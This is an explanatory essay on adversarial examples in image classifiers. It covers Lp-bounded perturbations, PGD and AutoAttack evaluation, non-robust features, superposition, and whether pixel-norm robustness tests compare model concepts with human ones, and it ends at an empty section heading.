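# Testing whether a model's concepts match human ones: Lp-bounded perturbations, perceptual metrics and unrestricted adversarial examples

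## Model concepts, human concepts and pixel distance

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". The best classifiers are trained on labelled photographs and match or exceed human accuracy on new photographs of the same sort. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a change too small for a person to see could make such a classifier return a different label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. The effect persists despite more than a decade of attempts to remove it, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) treats it as a property of most convolutional networks, a standard design for image classifiers.

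People see the same cat in both pictures. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) concluded roughly that such a classifier never had our concept of a cat, writing that classifiers that do very well on test photographs "are not learning the true underlying concepts". Whether that follows, and whether searching for invisible changes is a good way to compare a model's concept with a human one, depends on what "concept" means and on which pictures are compared. There is some reason to doubt the method. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found that four classifiers trained to ignore small changes predicted people's choices about as well as a coin toss on pictures built to make each of them disagree with another classifier.

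### Two labelling functions

A computer represents a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels as a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, with a red, a green and a blue value for each of the 1,024 pixels. A classifier is a function f from such lists to labels. It usually computes a probability for each label and returns the most probable one.

Human judgments define a second function, h, from the same lists to labels. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives this function an extra output for pictures that show none of the categories, such as a scribble in a task about digits. Most classifiers have no such output, so they return a label like "cat" or "truck" even for television static.

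The model concept of a cat is then the set of all pictures for which f returns "cat", and the human concept is the set for which h does. Learning theory uses "concept" in this sense, which leaves out reasons: two functions could pick out the same pictures on different grounds. The definition also treats people as if they always agreed with one another. Human labels can also differ from the truth. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) defines adversarial examples by their departure from correct behaviour and treats human labels as an approximation to it. One of the thousand categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is the dhole, a wild dog that few people could name. A classifier that returns "dhole" for a photograph of one is right but disagrees with most people, and that disagreement counts as a mismatch between concepts.

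Concept divergence begins with the set on which the two functions differ:

D = { x : f(x) ≠ h(x) }

This disagreement set contains photographs of cats that the classifier calls dogs. It also contains every picture that people call "none" but the classifier assigns to a class.

### How large is the disagreement?

If each of a picture's 3,072 values can take 256 levels, as in ordinary image files, there are 256 to the power 3,072 possible pictures, a number with about 7,400 digits. Almost all of them look like static, and people would answer "none" to nearly every one. A classifier without a "none" output therefore disagrees with people on almost every possible picture, however well it handles photographs. The share of possible pictures that fall in D is close to 100% for every such classifier, so it can't be used to compare them.

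An obvious fix is to count only the labels that a classifier assigns with confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on random noise, using a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 colour pictures in ten categories). The network gave some category a probability above one half on 93.4% of 1,000 noise pictures, and its average confidence on those mistakes was 84.4%. But they could also train a network to make no mistakes on noise with almost no change in its accuracy on ordinary pictures, so the count can fall to zero even when the network's performance on real pictures is about the same.

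In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define a model concept as the set of inputs for which a network gives a category more than 90% probability. They sample this set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network passes that threshold, then estimate how many independent directions the resulting pictures vary in. The estimate was about 3,060 directions out of 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a category. Even for the networks most resistant to small changes, it was near 250. Since volume tends to grow exponentially with dimension, they infer that networks confidently accept exponentially many pictures that people would reject. That is probably right about pixel space as a whole, but the comparison is a little uneven. The human figure comes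 from natural photographs, a narrower set than everything a person would call a cat, which includes pictures of cats with light speckle added. Samples that start as noise will also tend to keep the spread of noise.

At the other extreme, one can weight each picture by how often it occurs in the world, or at least in the test set. The size of D is then the ordinary error rate, which is small for a good classifier. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, show how much the choice of weighting matters. They built an artificial visual task with a known true boundary between the categories and trained networks on practically unlimited data. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often blatant. When they allowed only pictures that the task could produce, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and most of the remaining ones lay near the true boundary,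 where people also find the pictures hard.

The distance between the two concepts is therefore undefined until someone specifies the collection of pictures and the weights. Security researchers make this choice by asking what an attacker could do. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sets out a range of options, from changes no person could detect to any input at all. Someone comparing concepts has no attacker to consider, so they must justify the choice on other grounds.

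A search for small changes measures the distance to the closest disagreement. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) relates this distance to the error rate under random noise in the simplest case, a classifier whose boundary is a flat plane. Suppose we add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of a picture's 3,072 values, and the classifier errs on 1% of the noisy pictures. A typical noisy picture lies at distance 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54, from the original. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the plane can cause an error, and that part has a standard deviation of 0.1. An error rate of 1% therefore puts the plane 2.33 standard deviations from the original, at a distance of about 0.23. The nearest error is more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical noisy picture is.

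Real networks do not have flat boundaries, but this prediction was close to correct for most of the test pictures that Ford and colleagues examined. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves a related theorem for an artificial dataset of points on spheres, where any model's error rate alone limits the average distance from a point to the nearest error. A disagreement set can therefore have a tiny probability and still pass close to almost every picture.

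This weakens the inference that a model has a different concept because an invisible change flips its label, but does not refute it, because the location of the disagreement matters as well as the amount. People expect some dispute over a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog, but a disagreement right next to a clear photograph of a cat falls where they have no doubt. The size of D, however it is weighted, does not measure this difference.

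### Pixel distance and the ball

"Small" needs a definition too. Write δ for the list of differences between the altered picture and the original, one for each of the 3,072 values. An Lp norm turns that list into a single size. For p of 1 or more, one raises the absolute differences to the power p, adds them up and takes the p-th root. Four members of the family matter here:

- L0 is the number of values that changed (strictly speaking it is not a norm, but the name has stuck).
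- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L-infinity is the largest single change.

Two changes to a 32 by 32 image show how differently the Lp distances behave. The first adds or subtracts 8/255 at every value, a common limit in work on CIFAR-10, and the second turns one black pixel white.

| Measure | Every value changed by 8/255 | One black pixel turned white |
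|---|---|---|
| L0 | 3,072 | 3 |
| L1 | 96.4 | 3 |
| L2 | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| L-infinity | 0.031 | 1 |

The two alterations have nearly the same Euclidean length. The second is about 32 times larger than the first in L-infinity norm and 32 times smaller in L1 norm. A person sees the first as a faint change over the whole picture and the second as a white dot, and neither would make them mistake a cat for a dog.

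Changing every value by 8/255 can affect a classifier far more than adding one white dot. A very simple classifier might multiply each value by a weight and add up the results. If the average size of a weight is m, and each change goes in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by about 96m. The white dot, on a pixel with average weights, changes the total by at most 3m. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise mainly because thousands of tiny changes add up to a large one, and that the sum grows with the number of pixels.

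The Lp ball of radius ε around a picture is the set of all pictures whose Lp distance from it is at most ε. An L2 ball of radius 1.74 contains both alterations in the table, but an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 contains only the first.

### Why researchers adopted the ball

The original argument, from Szegedy and colleagues, was that a small perturbation cannot change what object a picture shows. They searched for the smallest perturbation, measured by Euclidean length, that would produce a wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues preferred L-infinity because digital images often store each value in 8 bits, which discards any difference below 1/255. They argued that a classifier should not respond to differences too small for the image to store.

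That argument covers only very small radii. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, the same paper used a radius of 0.25, about 64 times the 8-bit step. Its justification for this larger radius was that the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them after such a change.

Both arguments use the ball to reduce the need for human labelling. Checking whether f and h differ on a new picture requires its human label, and asking people about every picture that a search produces is slow and expensive. If nothing inside the ball changes the category, the new picture has the same label as the original. Goodfellow later described the ball as a "toy game" that extends known labels to nearby unlabelled points. On this account, the radius should be as large as possible without changing the category, whether or not people can see the change. Ideally,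 one would test on every possible input, but no one can label them all.

Goodfellow's lecture also compares the norms for this purpose, using MNIST digits. Random noise of up to 0.3 per value leaves a 4 readable but moves it an L2 distance of 4.8. The dataset contains another 4 that is only 2.83 from a 9, so an L2 ball large enough to include the noisy image would also include the 9 if it were centered on that other 4. L-infinity distance orders these cases correctly, since the noise measures 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart. But that pair is also a 4 and a 9, and the image halfway between them is 0.38 from each. With a radius of 0.4, the halfway image would be given both labels, at least one of which must be wrong.

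### Four cases

If we change a picture that f and h label the same way, the new picture lies either inside or outside the ball, and its human label either stays the same or changes to another category.

| | Human label kept | Human label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ball | The model should keep its answer. If it does not, the picture is a sensitivity example. | The model should switch to the new label. If it keeps the old one, the picture is an invariance example. |
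| Outside the ball | The model should keep its answer. If it does not, the picture is an unrestricted adversarial example. | The model should switch to the new label. If it gives any other, the picture is an unrestricted adversarial example. |

The standard test covers only the top row and assumes that the top right cell is empty. If people see a new category in an altered image, the test is wrong to pass a model that keeps its old answer and to fail one that switches to the new category. Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits by hand within an L-infinity radius of 0.4 and found that most people read a new digit in 88% of them.

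*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced the distinction between errors of too much sensitivity and errors of too much invariance, and set no limit on how much an image could change. Tramèr and colleagues added a limit because, without one, finding invariance errors is trivial when only the model's final label counts. Given an 8, any ordinary image of another digit that the model misreads as an 8 would qualify.

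Much of what happens outside laboratories falls in the bottom left cell. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a boxing match and crops or re-films it to get past an automatic copyright filter. This creates an enormous pixel distance from the original, but viewers still see the same match.

Unrestricted adversarial examples can also fall outside the bottom row. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, define them as all pictures that people can label and that the model labels differently. Under this definition, sensitivity and invariance examples are special cases that lie near a known picture. Some later authors add conditions to the definition.

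Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, lists three definitions of an adversarial example that correspond to parts of the table. The narrowest counts any change in the model's answer within the ball, which is the top row. A wider one counts any change in the model's answer that leaves the human label unchanged, which is the left column. The widest counts any disagreement between the model and the human label, including confident answers to meaningless patterns, which is the disagreement set D. This last definition is the only one that requires a person to label every picture, because no picture can inherit its label from another.

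## Testing a model with small perturbations, and what the result shows

In the small-perturbation test, the tester first chooses a norm and a radius. Most published results use an L-infinity radius of 8/255 or an L2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and an L-infinity radius of 4/255 on ImageNet. For each test picture that the model classifies correctly, the tester searches within the chosen radius for a picture that the model labels differently. Robust accuracy is the share of all test pictures that the model classifies correctly and for which this search fails.

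### Searching the ball

A ball contains too many pictures to check them all, so an attack searches it by following the gradient of the classifier's loss. The loss on a picture grows as the probability the classifier gives the correct label shrinks, and is usually the negative logarithm of that probability. The gradient has one entry for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose slightly. Training uses gradients to change the network's weights so that the loss falls, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture so that the loss rises.

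The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD (the "descent" is on the negative of the loss). Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give an update for the L-infinity ball that amounts to this:

δₜ = proj( δₜ₋₁ + α · sign( ∇L(x + δₜ₋₁, y) ) )

Here x is the original picture, y its correct label, δ the perturbation, L the loss and α the step size. In words:

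1. Pick a random starting perturbation inside the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the perturbed picture.
3. Raise each pixel value by α if its gradient entry is positive, and lower it by α if the entry is negative.
4. Cut back any value that has moved more than ε from the original, and any that has left the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times, then check the model's label.

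The attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry because the L-infinity norm limits every value separately, so moving one value by the full 8/255 leaves just as much room for the others. An L2 limit applies to all the values together, so the attack instead moves along the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the whole perturbation whenever it grows longer than ε. With a step size of 2/255 and a radius of 8/255, a pixel value can go from its original level to the edge of its allowed range in four steps. Bartoldson and colleagues ran 40 steps when they evaluated a model with PGD.

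Adversarial training runs the same search during training. At each training step, the trainer attacks the current batch of pictures, usually for about ten PGD steps, then updates the weights on the attacked pictures with their original labels. This takes roughly nine times as much computation per training step.

### Why the score is an upper bound

A failed search does not prove that the ball is free of errors. Salvatore and colleagues point out that a stronger attack might still find one, so the measured robustness can only overstate the true robustness. PGD also fails on some networks because their gradients are close to zero or point in useless directions, even though errors lie nearby.

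For this reason researchers usually report accuracy under AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and use different losses. The third searches for the nearest point on the model's decision boundary. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the picture at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. For the four ImageNet classifiers that Reznik and colleagues compared with people, accuracy was 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under 100 steps of PGD.

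AutoAttack overstates robustness too. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, lists a CIFAR-10 model called MeanSparse that scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to an unusual component of the model lowered its score to 73.10%, which moved it below another model that had a lower AutoAttack score.

A 2024 model from Bartoldson and colleagues has the best CIFAR-10 result on the RobustBench leaderboard at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered pictures. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. For ImageNet at 4/255, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 62.12% as the highest accuracy under AutoAttack among RobustBench's models, with 78.80% on unaltered pictures.

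Models can probably score higher than the ImageNet leaderboard shows. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that a very large network trained on more than a billion web images beat the earlier record by 11.4 points. The best leaderboard score at the time was about 59.6%, so the new score should be near 71%, well above that of every model in Bunzel's survey.

Robust networks are less accurate on ordinary pictures than ordinarily trained ones. In the cases where Bunzel could find an ordinarily trained network of exactly the same design, the gap averaged 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. More computing power improves robustness only slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90% however large the model, and that reaching that level with current methods would take around 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best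 processors of 2024.

### From a failed test to a different concept

An ordinary network fails the test almost completely, and even the best robust ones fail on more than a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures. The argument from such failures to a difference in concepts has four parts:

1. The model gives two pictures different labels.
2. People cannot tell the two pictures apart.
3. If people cannot tell two pictures apart, the human concept treats them alike.
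4. So the model's answer depends on something that makes no difference to the human concept.

Premise 2 is often slightly false, because a change of 8/255 can be visible as a faint pattern. This does little to weaken the argument, which only requires that people see the same object in both pictures.

Premise 3 has a more serious problem. A photograph of a cat can be turned into a photograph of a truck by changing one pixel value at a time by 1/255. People cannot distinguish neighbouring pictures in this sequence, but any rule that labels every picture, and labels the two photographs correctly, must switch from "cat" to "truck" somewhere along it. A majority vote among people would switch too. If premise 3 held for every pair of pictures, the human label could never change along the sequence, and the truck would count as a cat. The premise is reliable only for clear cases, meaning pictures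 far from any point where people would hesitate. The argument therefore works only if the model's label switches next to a clear photograph, which it does for ordinary networks.

With that restriction, the argument shows that the model's concepts and human ones, as sets of pictures, differ by at least one picture. Any single mistake by the model shows the same thing. People who use the argument generally want the stronger conclusion that the model classifies ordinary pictures using something other than what people use.

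A mistake doesn't necessarily show that a model has a different concept from ours. People who know how to add still get some sums wrong when they are tired, and we don't conclude that they were doing a different operation. Linguists make a similar distinction between competence and performance. Adversarial pictures rarely occur unless someone searches for them, so the model may have roughly our concept of a cat and misapply it to a few unusual images.

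The analogy is imperfect because a tired person gets the sum right after a night's sleep, whereas a fixed classifier gives the same picture the same wrong label every time. There is no better condition in which its "real" competence would show. But the objection can be tested. If adversarial errors are slips, they should be specific to one trained network, and the perturbations should contain nothing that helps to classify ordinary pictures.

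*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) similarly distinguishes examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights from examples that exploit features of the data. It uses the term "adversarial bugs" only for the first kind. Whether examples that exploit features of the data exist is an empirical question.

### What the perturbations contain

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that it does. They define a feature as any function φ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For a task with two categories, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

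E[ y · φ(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation of each picture:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · φ(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can cancel or reverse it. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so the loss doesn't favour ears and tails over a faint pattern that predicts "cat" equally well.

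In their first experiment, they tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They took an adversarially trained network and recorded the values in its last layer before the output for each training picture. They then started from a different, randomly chosen training picture and adjusted its pixels until that layer gave nearly the same values. They gave the adjusted picture the label of the picture whose values it matched. Because the starting picture was random, anything in it that the network ignored was unrelated to the label. The resulting "robust" training set contained mainly the features that a robust network uses. They built a "non-robust" set in the same way from an ordinary network.

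They then trained new networks on both sets in the ordinary way, without attacks, and tested them on the unmodified test pictures.

| Training set and method | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 radius 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original pictures, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust set, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
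| Non-robust set, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training data raised robust accuracy at the smaller radius from about 4% to 48%, so the vulnerability comes partly from the pictures and not only from the way networks learn. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their procedure resembles distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. But the results held when the new network had a different design from the one that produced the robust set, which suggests that the set does not merely pass on that network's behaviour.

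The second experiment bears more directly on the performance objection. For each training picture, the researchers chose a wrong category, added a perturbation of L2 length at most 0.5 that made an ordinary network assign the picture to that category, and relabelled the picture to match. To a person, the resulting training set looks like clear photographs with incorrect labels.

In one version they chose the wrong category at random. In the other they always used the next category in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every deer "dog". A network that learned from the visible content of this second set would label an ordinary deer "dog" and get every test picture wrong.

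| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, next category as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet categories into nine broad ones, such as "dog" and "insect". Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The networks learned to recognise real deer by training on pictures of cats with invisible perturbations added.

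With random relabelling, a perturbation towards "deer" might add a trace of visible deer, which the model could then learn from. Gabriel Goh found in a published reply that such traces account for a small amount of the accuracy. The next-category version largely avoids this problem, because a model that relied on visible content there would learn the wrong categories. The 43.7% accuracy is hard to explain unless the perturbations carry information that predicts the category in ordinary photographs.

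This also explains transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool others. Networks that learn the same faint patterns can be fooled by the same perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a next-category set whose perturbations came from an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a common design. The better a design learned from this set, the more often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinarily trained networks of that design.

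Some adversarial examples are slips, however. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran's construction of adversarial examples that do not transfer to other models and from which a new network cannot learn. The performance objection therefore holds for some adversarial examples and fails for others, and low robust accuracy does not show how many there are of each kind. To find out, one has to either test whether the examples transfer or train a new network on them.

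### Non-robust according to which norm?

Whether a feature is robust depends on which perturbations are allowed, and so on the norm and radius. Ilyas and colleagues work this out for a simple case with two categories, each a Gaussian cloud of points. The clouds are centred at μ and −μ and have the same spread, given by a covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier computes the score xᵀΣ⁻¹μ for an input x and answers according to its sign. Because the score divides by the spread, the classifier relies heavily on directions in which the data vary little.

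For example, suppose a classifier uses two measurements, x₁ and x₂. The first averages +1 in one category and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second is the better clue, because its averages lie two standard deviations from zero and the first's lie only one. The best classifier computes the score x₁ + 40x₂ and is right 98.7% of the time.

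The score is 5 at the centre of the positive category, the point (1, 0.1). Moving the second measurement by 0.125 brings the score to zero, although the centres of the two categories are about 2 apart. A classifier that used only the first measurement would not switch until that measurement moved by 1, but it would be right only 84.1% of the time.

If we instead divide each measurement by its standard deviation before measuring distance, the shift of 0.125 becomes 2.5 units, which is more than the distance from the centre of a category to zero on either measurement. The second measurement no longer looks fragile, although the classifier and the data are unchanged. Ilyas and colleagues prove more generally that, for a given total spread, vulnerability to L2 perturbations is lowest when the data vary equally in every direction, which is when the L2 norm and the geometry of the data agree. Training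 against L2 perturbations leaves the learned centres unchanged and blends the learned spread with an equal spread in all directions, so the classifier relies a little more on the norm and a little less on the data.

A non-robust feature of an image can still be visible to people. Faint stripes that differ from their background by 5/255 may be visible, yet an attacker with an L-infinity radius of 8/255 can erase or reverse them. If a norm tracked human vision, the non-robust features would be exactly the invisible ones, but pixel norms track it only roughly. What the relabelling experiment shows about human concepts depends on people being unable to see the perturbations, which a small norm alone does not guarantee.

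### Patterns that people miss, or artefacts?

If networks use predictive patterns that people cannot see, the networks may not be the ones in error. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) argued that such features might be real patterns in the world that people miss, or artefacts of how networks process their input. If the patterns are real, a network could resemble an instrument that detects something beyond human senses. Artefacts could also predict labels well, but we might learn little from them about the objects being classified, such as cats.

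The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues do not show whether the features a model uses come from the objects themselves or from how the photographs were collected. Their test pictures come from the same collections as their training pictures, so a pattern introduced when the photographs were gathered and shrunk could predict the category in both sets, just as a pattern in cats' fur could. A better test would check whether the features still predict the category in photographs from other cameras and sources.

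The model's concept differs from the human one whether the patterns are real or artefacts of a dataset, but the kind of difference depends on which they are. If the patterns are real, the network and a person are like two birdwatchers who share the concept of a robin but recognise it by different evidence, one by song and the other by plumage. The comparison holds until an attacker changes the patterns without changing the object in the picture. If the patterns are artefacts, the network has learned something closer to "picture that the collectors labelled as a cat" than to "cat".

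### Features that share directions

Recent work offers an explanation in which the network may have the right features and store them badly. Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, and researchers often model a feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with 500 numbers has room for only 500 mutually perpendicular directions. Networks seem to represent many more features than that by letting the directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write what a later layer reads for feature j as

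reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction. The sum is interference. Ordinary pictures activate few features at once, which keeps it small. An attacker can activate many features slightly, each with the sign that pushes feature j the desired way. If 100 features each overlap with j by 0.1, adding 0.05 to each of them shifts the reading of j by 0.5, though no single one contributes more than 0.005.

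Stevinson and colleagues tested this on an artificial task. Each input listed amounts of evidence for several categories, and the correct label was the category with the largest total, so they could recompute the correct label after any perturbation. They forced the network to represent the categories in fewer dimensions than there were categories, which made the representations overlap. The perturbations that PGD found closely matched the directions predicted from these overlaps, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). When the network had one dimension per category, all 1,000 attacks failed, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct one.

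Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units. More superposition generally made these networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, they could measure superposition only indirectly, using a second network trained to break each layer's output into a few separate features. The second network worked better on adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, which suggests that their features overlap less. Near the end of ResNet18, PGD examples activated about 2.8 times as many features as ordinary pictures.

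The evidence that superposition makes classifiers vulnerable is weaker for real classifiers than for artificial ones, because no one can yet remove superposition from a real network and see whether it becomes robust. Stevinson and colleagues varied the size of the last layer in a CIFAR-10 network. With two dimensions for ten categories, overlaps between the category directions predicted the pattern of the attacks well (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, and attacks still succeeded. Overlap in the last layer therefore cannot fully explain the vulnerability, though overlap in earlier layers might contribute. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability.

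An error of this kind could show that the network has a different concept from the human one, or that it encodes the same concept noisily. If a concept is a set of pictures, these are the same thing, because interference puts wrong pictures into the set. They differ only if we also consider what the network represents on the way to its answer. In the artificial task, "noisy encoding" is the better description, because the network has a direction for each category and uses the right evidence, and the errors vanish when the directions stop overlapping.

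The word "noisy" is misleading in one respect, because the errors are systematic. When correlations in the training data forced separately trained networks into the same arrangement of directions, 98% of attacks transferred between them, compared with 5% when the data left the arrangement free. The errors are therefore more like visual illusions than random slips. Most people see the two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion as unequal, and nobody concludes that they lack the concept of equal length. Unlike a classifier, though, people can check their answer another way, by measuring the lines.

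For photographs, the question is still open. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could also explain the relabelling experiment, if perturbations are mixtures of small amounts of many useful features. The 43.7% result would then support Ilyas and colleagues' conclusion that perturbations carry real information about categories, but it would not show that the network relies on alien features when it classifies an ordinary photograph of a deer. Stevinson and colleagues add that the same feature can be robust or brittle depending on its direction relative to those of other features. A failed test therefore shows that the boundary is in the wrong place near a clear photograph, but not which of these causes is responsible.

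### What a pass shows

When a model passes the robustness test on a picture, it gives the same answer for every image in the ball around that picture, but it could behave in almost any way elsewhere. For example, a program would have 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 if it stored the test pictures with their labels, returned the stored label for any image within 8/255 of one of them, and answered "truck" for everything else.

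Real robust models are not trained on the test pictures, so their stability near those pictures is good evidence that they are also stable near other photographs of the same sort. It is no evidence about where their boundary between cats and dogs lies, and Reznik and colleagues found robust classifiers that put this boundary where people do not.

Adversarial training nevertheless appears to bring models closer to people in ways that the test does not measure. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) displayed the gradient of the loss as a picture. It resembles noise for an ordinary network but tends to trace the edges and parts of the object for an adversarially trained one. When they attacked adversarially trained networks with a large radius, the altered pictures often looked like the category the network now assigned them.

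The robust training set of Ilyas and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they started from random noise and matched a robust network's last layer, the resulting images resembled the original photographs, but the images they got by matching an ordinary network's last layer did not.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, look for the smallest meaningful change to a picture that would alter a classifier's answer, and measure its size with features from robust networks. Their method produced gradual, recognisable changes, whereas distances based on pixels or on an ordinary network's features often led to ambiguous or adversarial pictures. Reznik and colleagues cite several studies in which pictures optimised on robust networks had the intended effect on people's judgments or on neural activity in monkeys.

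Part of this follows from the norm. In the two-measurement example, the ordinary classifier's gradient points along (1, 40), about 83 degrees away from the line between the category centres, which runs along (1, 0.1). Training against L2 perturbations turns the gradient towards that line. Ilyas and colleagues prove a result of this kind for their Gaussian model, which does not involve human vision. Recognisable gradients in real networks may mean that a penalty on small pixel changes happens to suppress many of the patterns that people cannot see, which would be a real but partial gain in similarity to human vision.

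The gain also varies between categories. Salvatore and colleagues generated pictures that robust networks confidently assign to a category, and found signs of agreement with human perception only in the few categories where those pictures varied in the fewest directions. A gradient, like robustness, is a local property. It can show that adding ears and whiskers would make a picture more cat-like to the network, but not how large the change must be before the network's label changes, or whether people would have changed their label by then.

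## Setting the radius: when a small perturbation changes what people see

The small-perturbation test is fair only if no perturbation inside the ball changes the label a person would give. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls this a subtle assumption of the standard method. The assumption holds if the radius is small enough, but a small ball leaves out most of the changes that people ignore. A larger ball includes more of those changes, but at some point it also includes images that people would label differently.

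### Why one radius cannot do both jobs

Tramèr and colleagues define the kind of distance that would avoid this problem. A distance is aligned with human labels if, for every picture x that people label y,

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever h(x₁) = y and h(x₂) ≠ y

Under an aligned distance, any picture of a cat must be closer to every other picture of a cat than to any picture of something else. Lp distances are far from meeting this condition. In one of their examples, replacing the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple changes the image by an L2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same L2 length is invisible. They also prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task.

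For a given picture x, they define the smallest class-changing perturbation as

ε\*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : people assign x + Δ to a category other than y }

Changes that only make the picture unrecognisable, so that people answer "none", do not count. The dilemma then follows in four steps:

1. Take a picture x that people call a cat, and let x₂ be the nearest picture that people put in another category, say "dog". Its distance from x is ε\*(x).
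2. If the distance is misaligned at x, some picture x₁ that people still call a cat is farther away than x₂. It might show the same cat a few pixels to the left.
3. Suppose the radius is smaller than ε\*(x). The ball contains neither x₁ nor x₂, so a model can pass the test on x and still call x₁ a dog. It is then too sensitive to a change that people ignore.
4. Suppose instead that the radius is ε\*(x) or more. The ball now contains x₂, and the model passes only if it calls x₂ a cat, which makes x₂ an invariance example.

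A model that passes the test at a small radius may still make errors of sensitivity, but one that passes at a large radius must make errors of invariance. The dilemma therefore doesn't show that every model must make one kind of error or the other. A model that always gave the human label would make neither, although it would fail the test on x at any radius of ε\*(x) or more. Since ε\*(x) varies from picture to picture, a single radius for a whole test set can be too small for some pictures and too large for others.

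An artificial task shows how much a test can miss when it checks for only one kind of error. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) used points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The correct label is the sphere a point lies on. Their classifier ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates and classifies each point by the length of the vector formed by the other 490. It labels nearly all random points correctly because the ignored coordinates usually add little to the total length.

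An attacker can fool the classifier by stretching a point on the inner sphere along the ignored coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere, which changes the correct label but not the classifier's answer. The attacker can also change the answer without changing the label, by shrinking an outer point's coordinates that the classifier uses and enlarging the ignored ones to keep the point on the outer sphere. Sensitivity attacks on the inner sphere fail, so the classifier would get a perfect score on a standard robustness test that used only inner points.

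### Invariance without a radius

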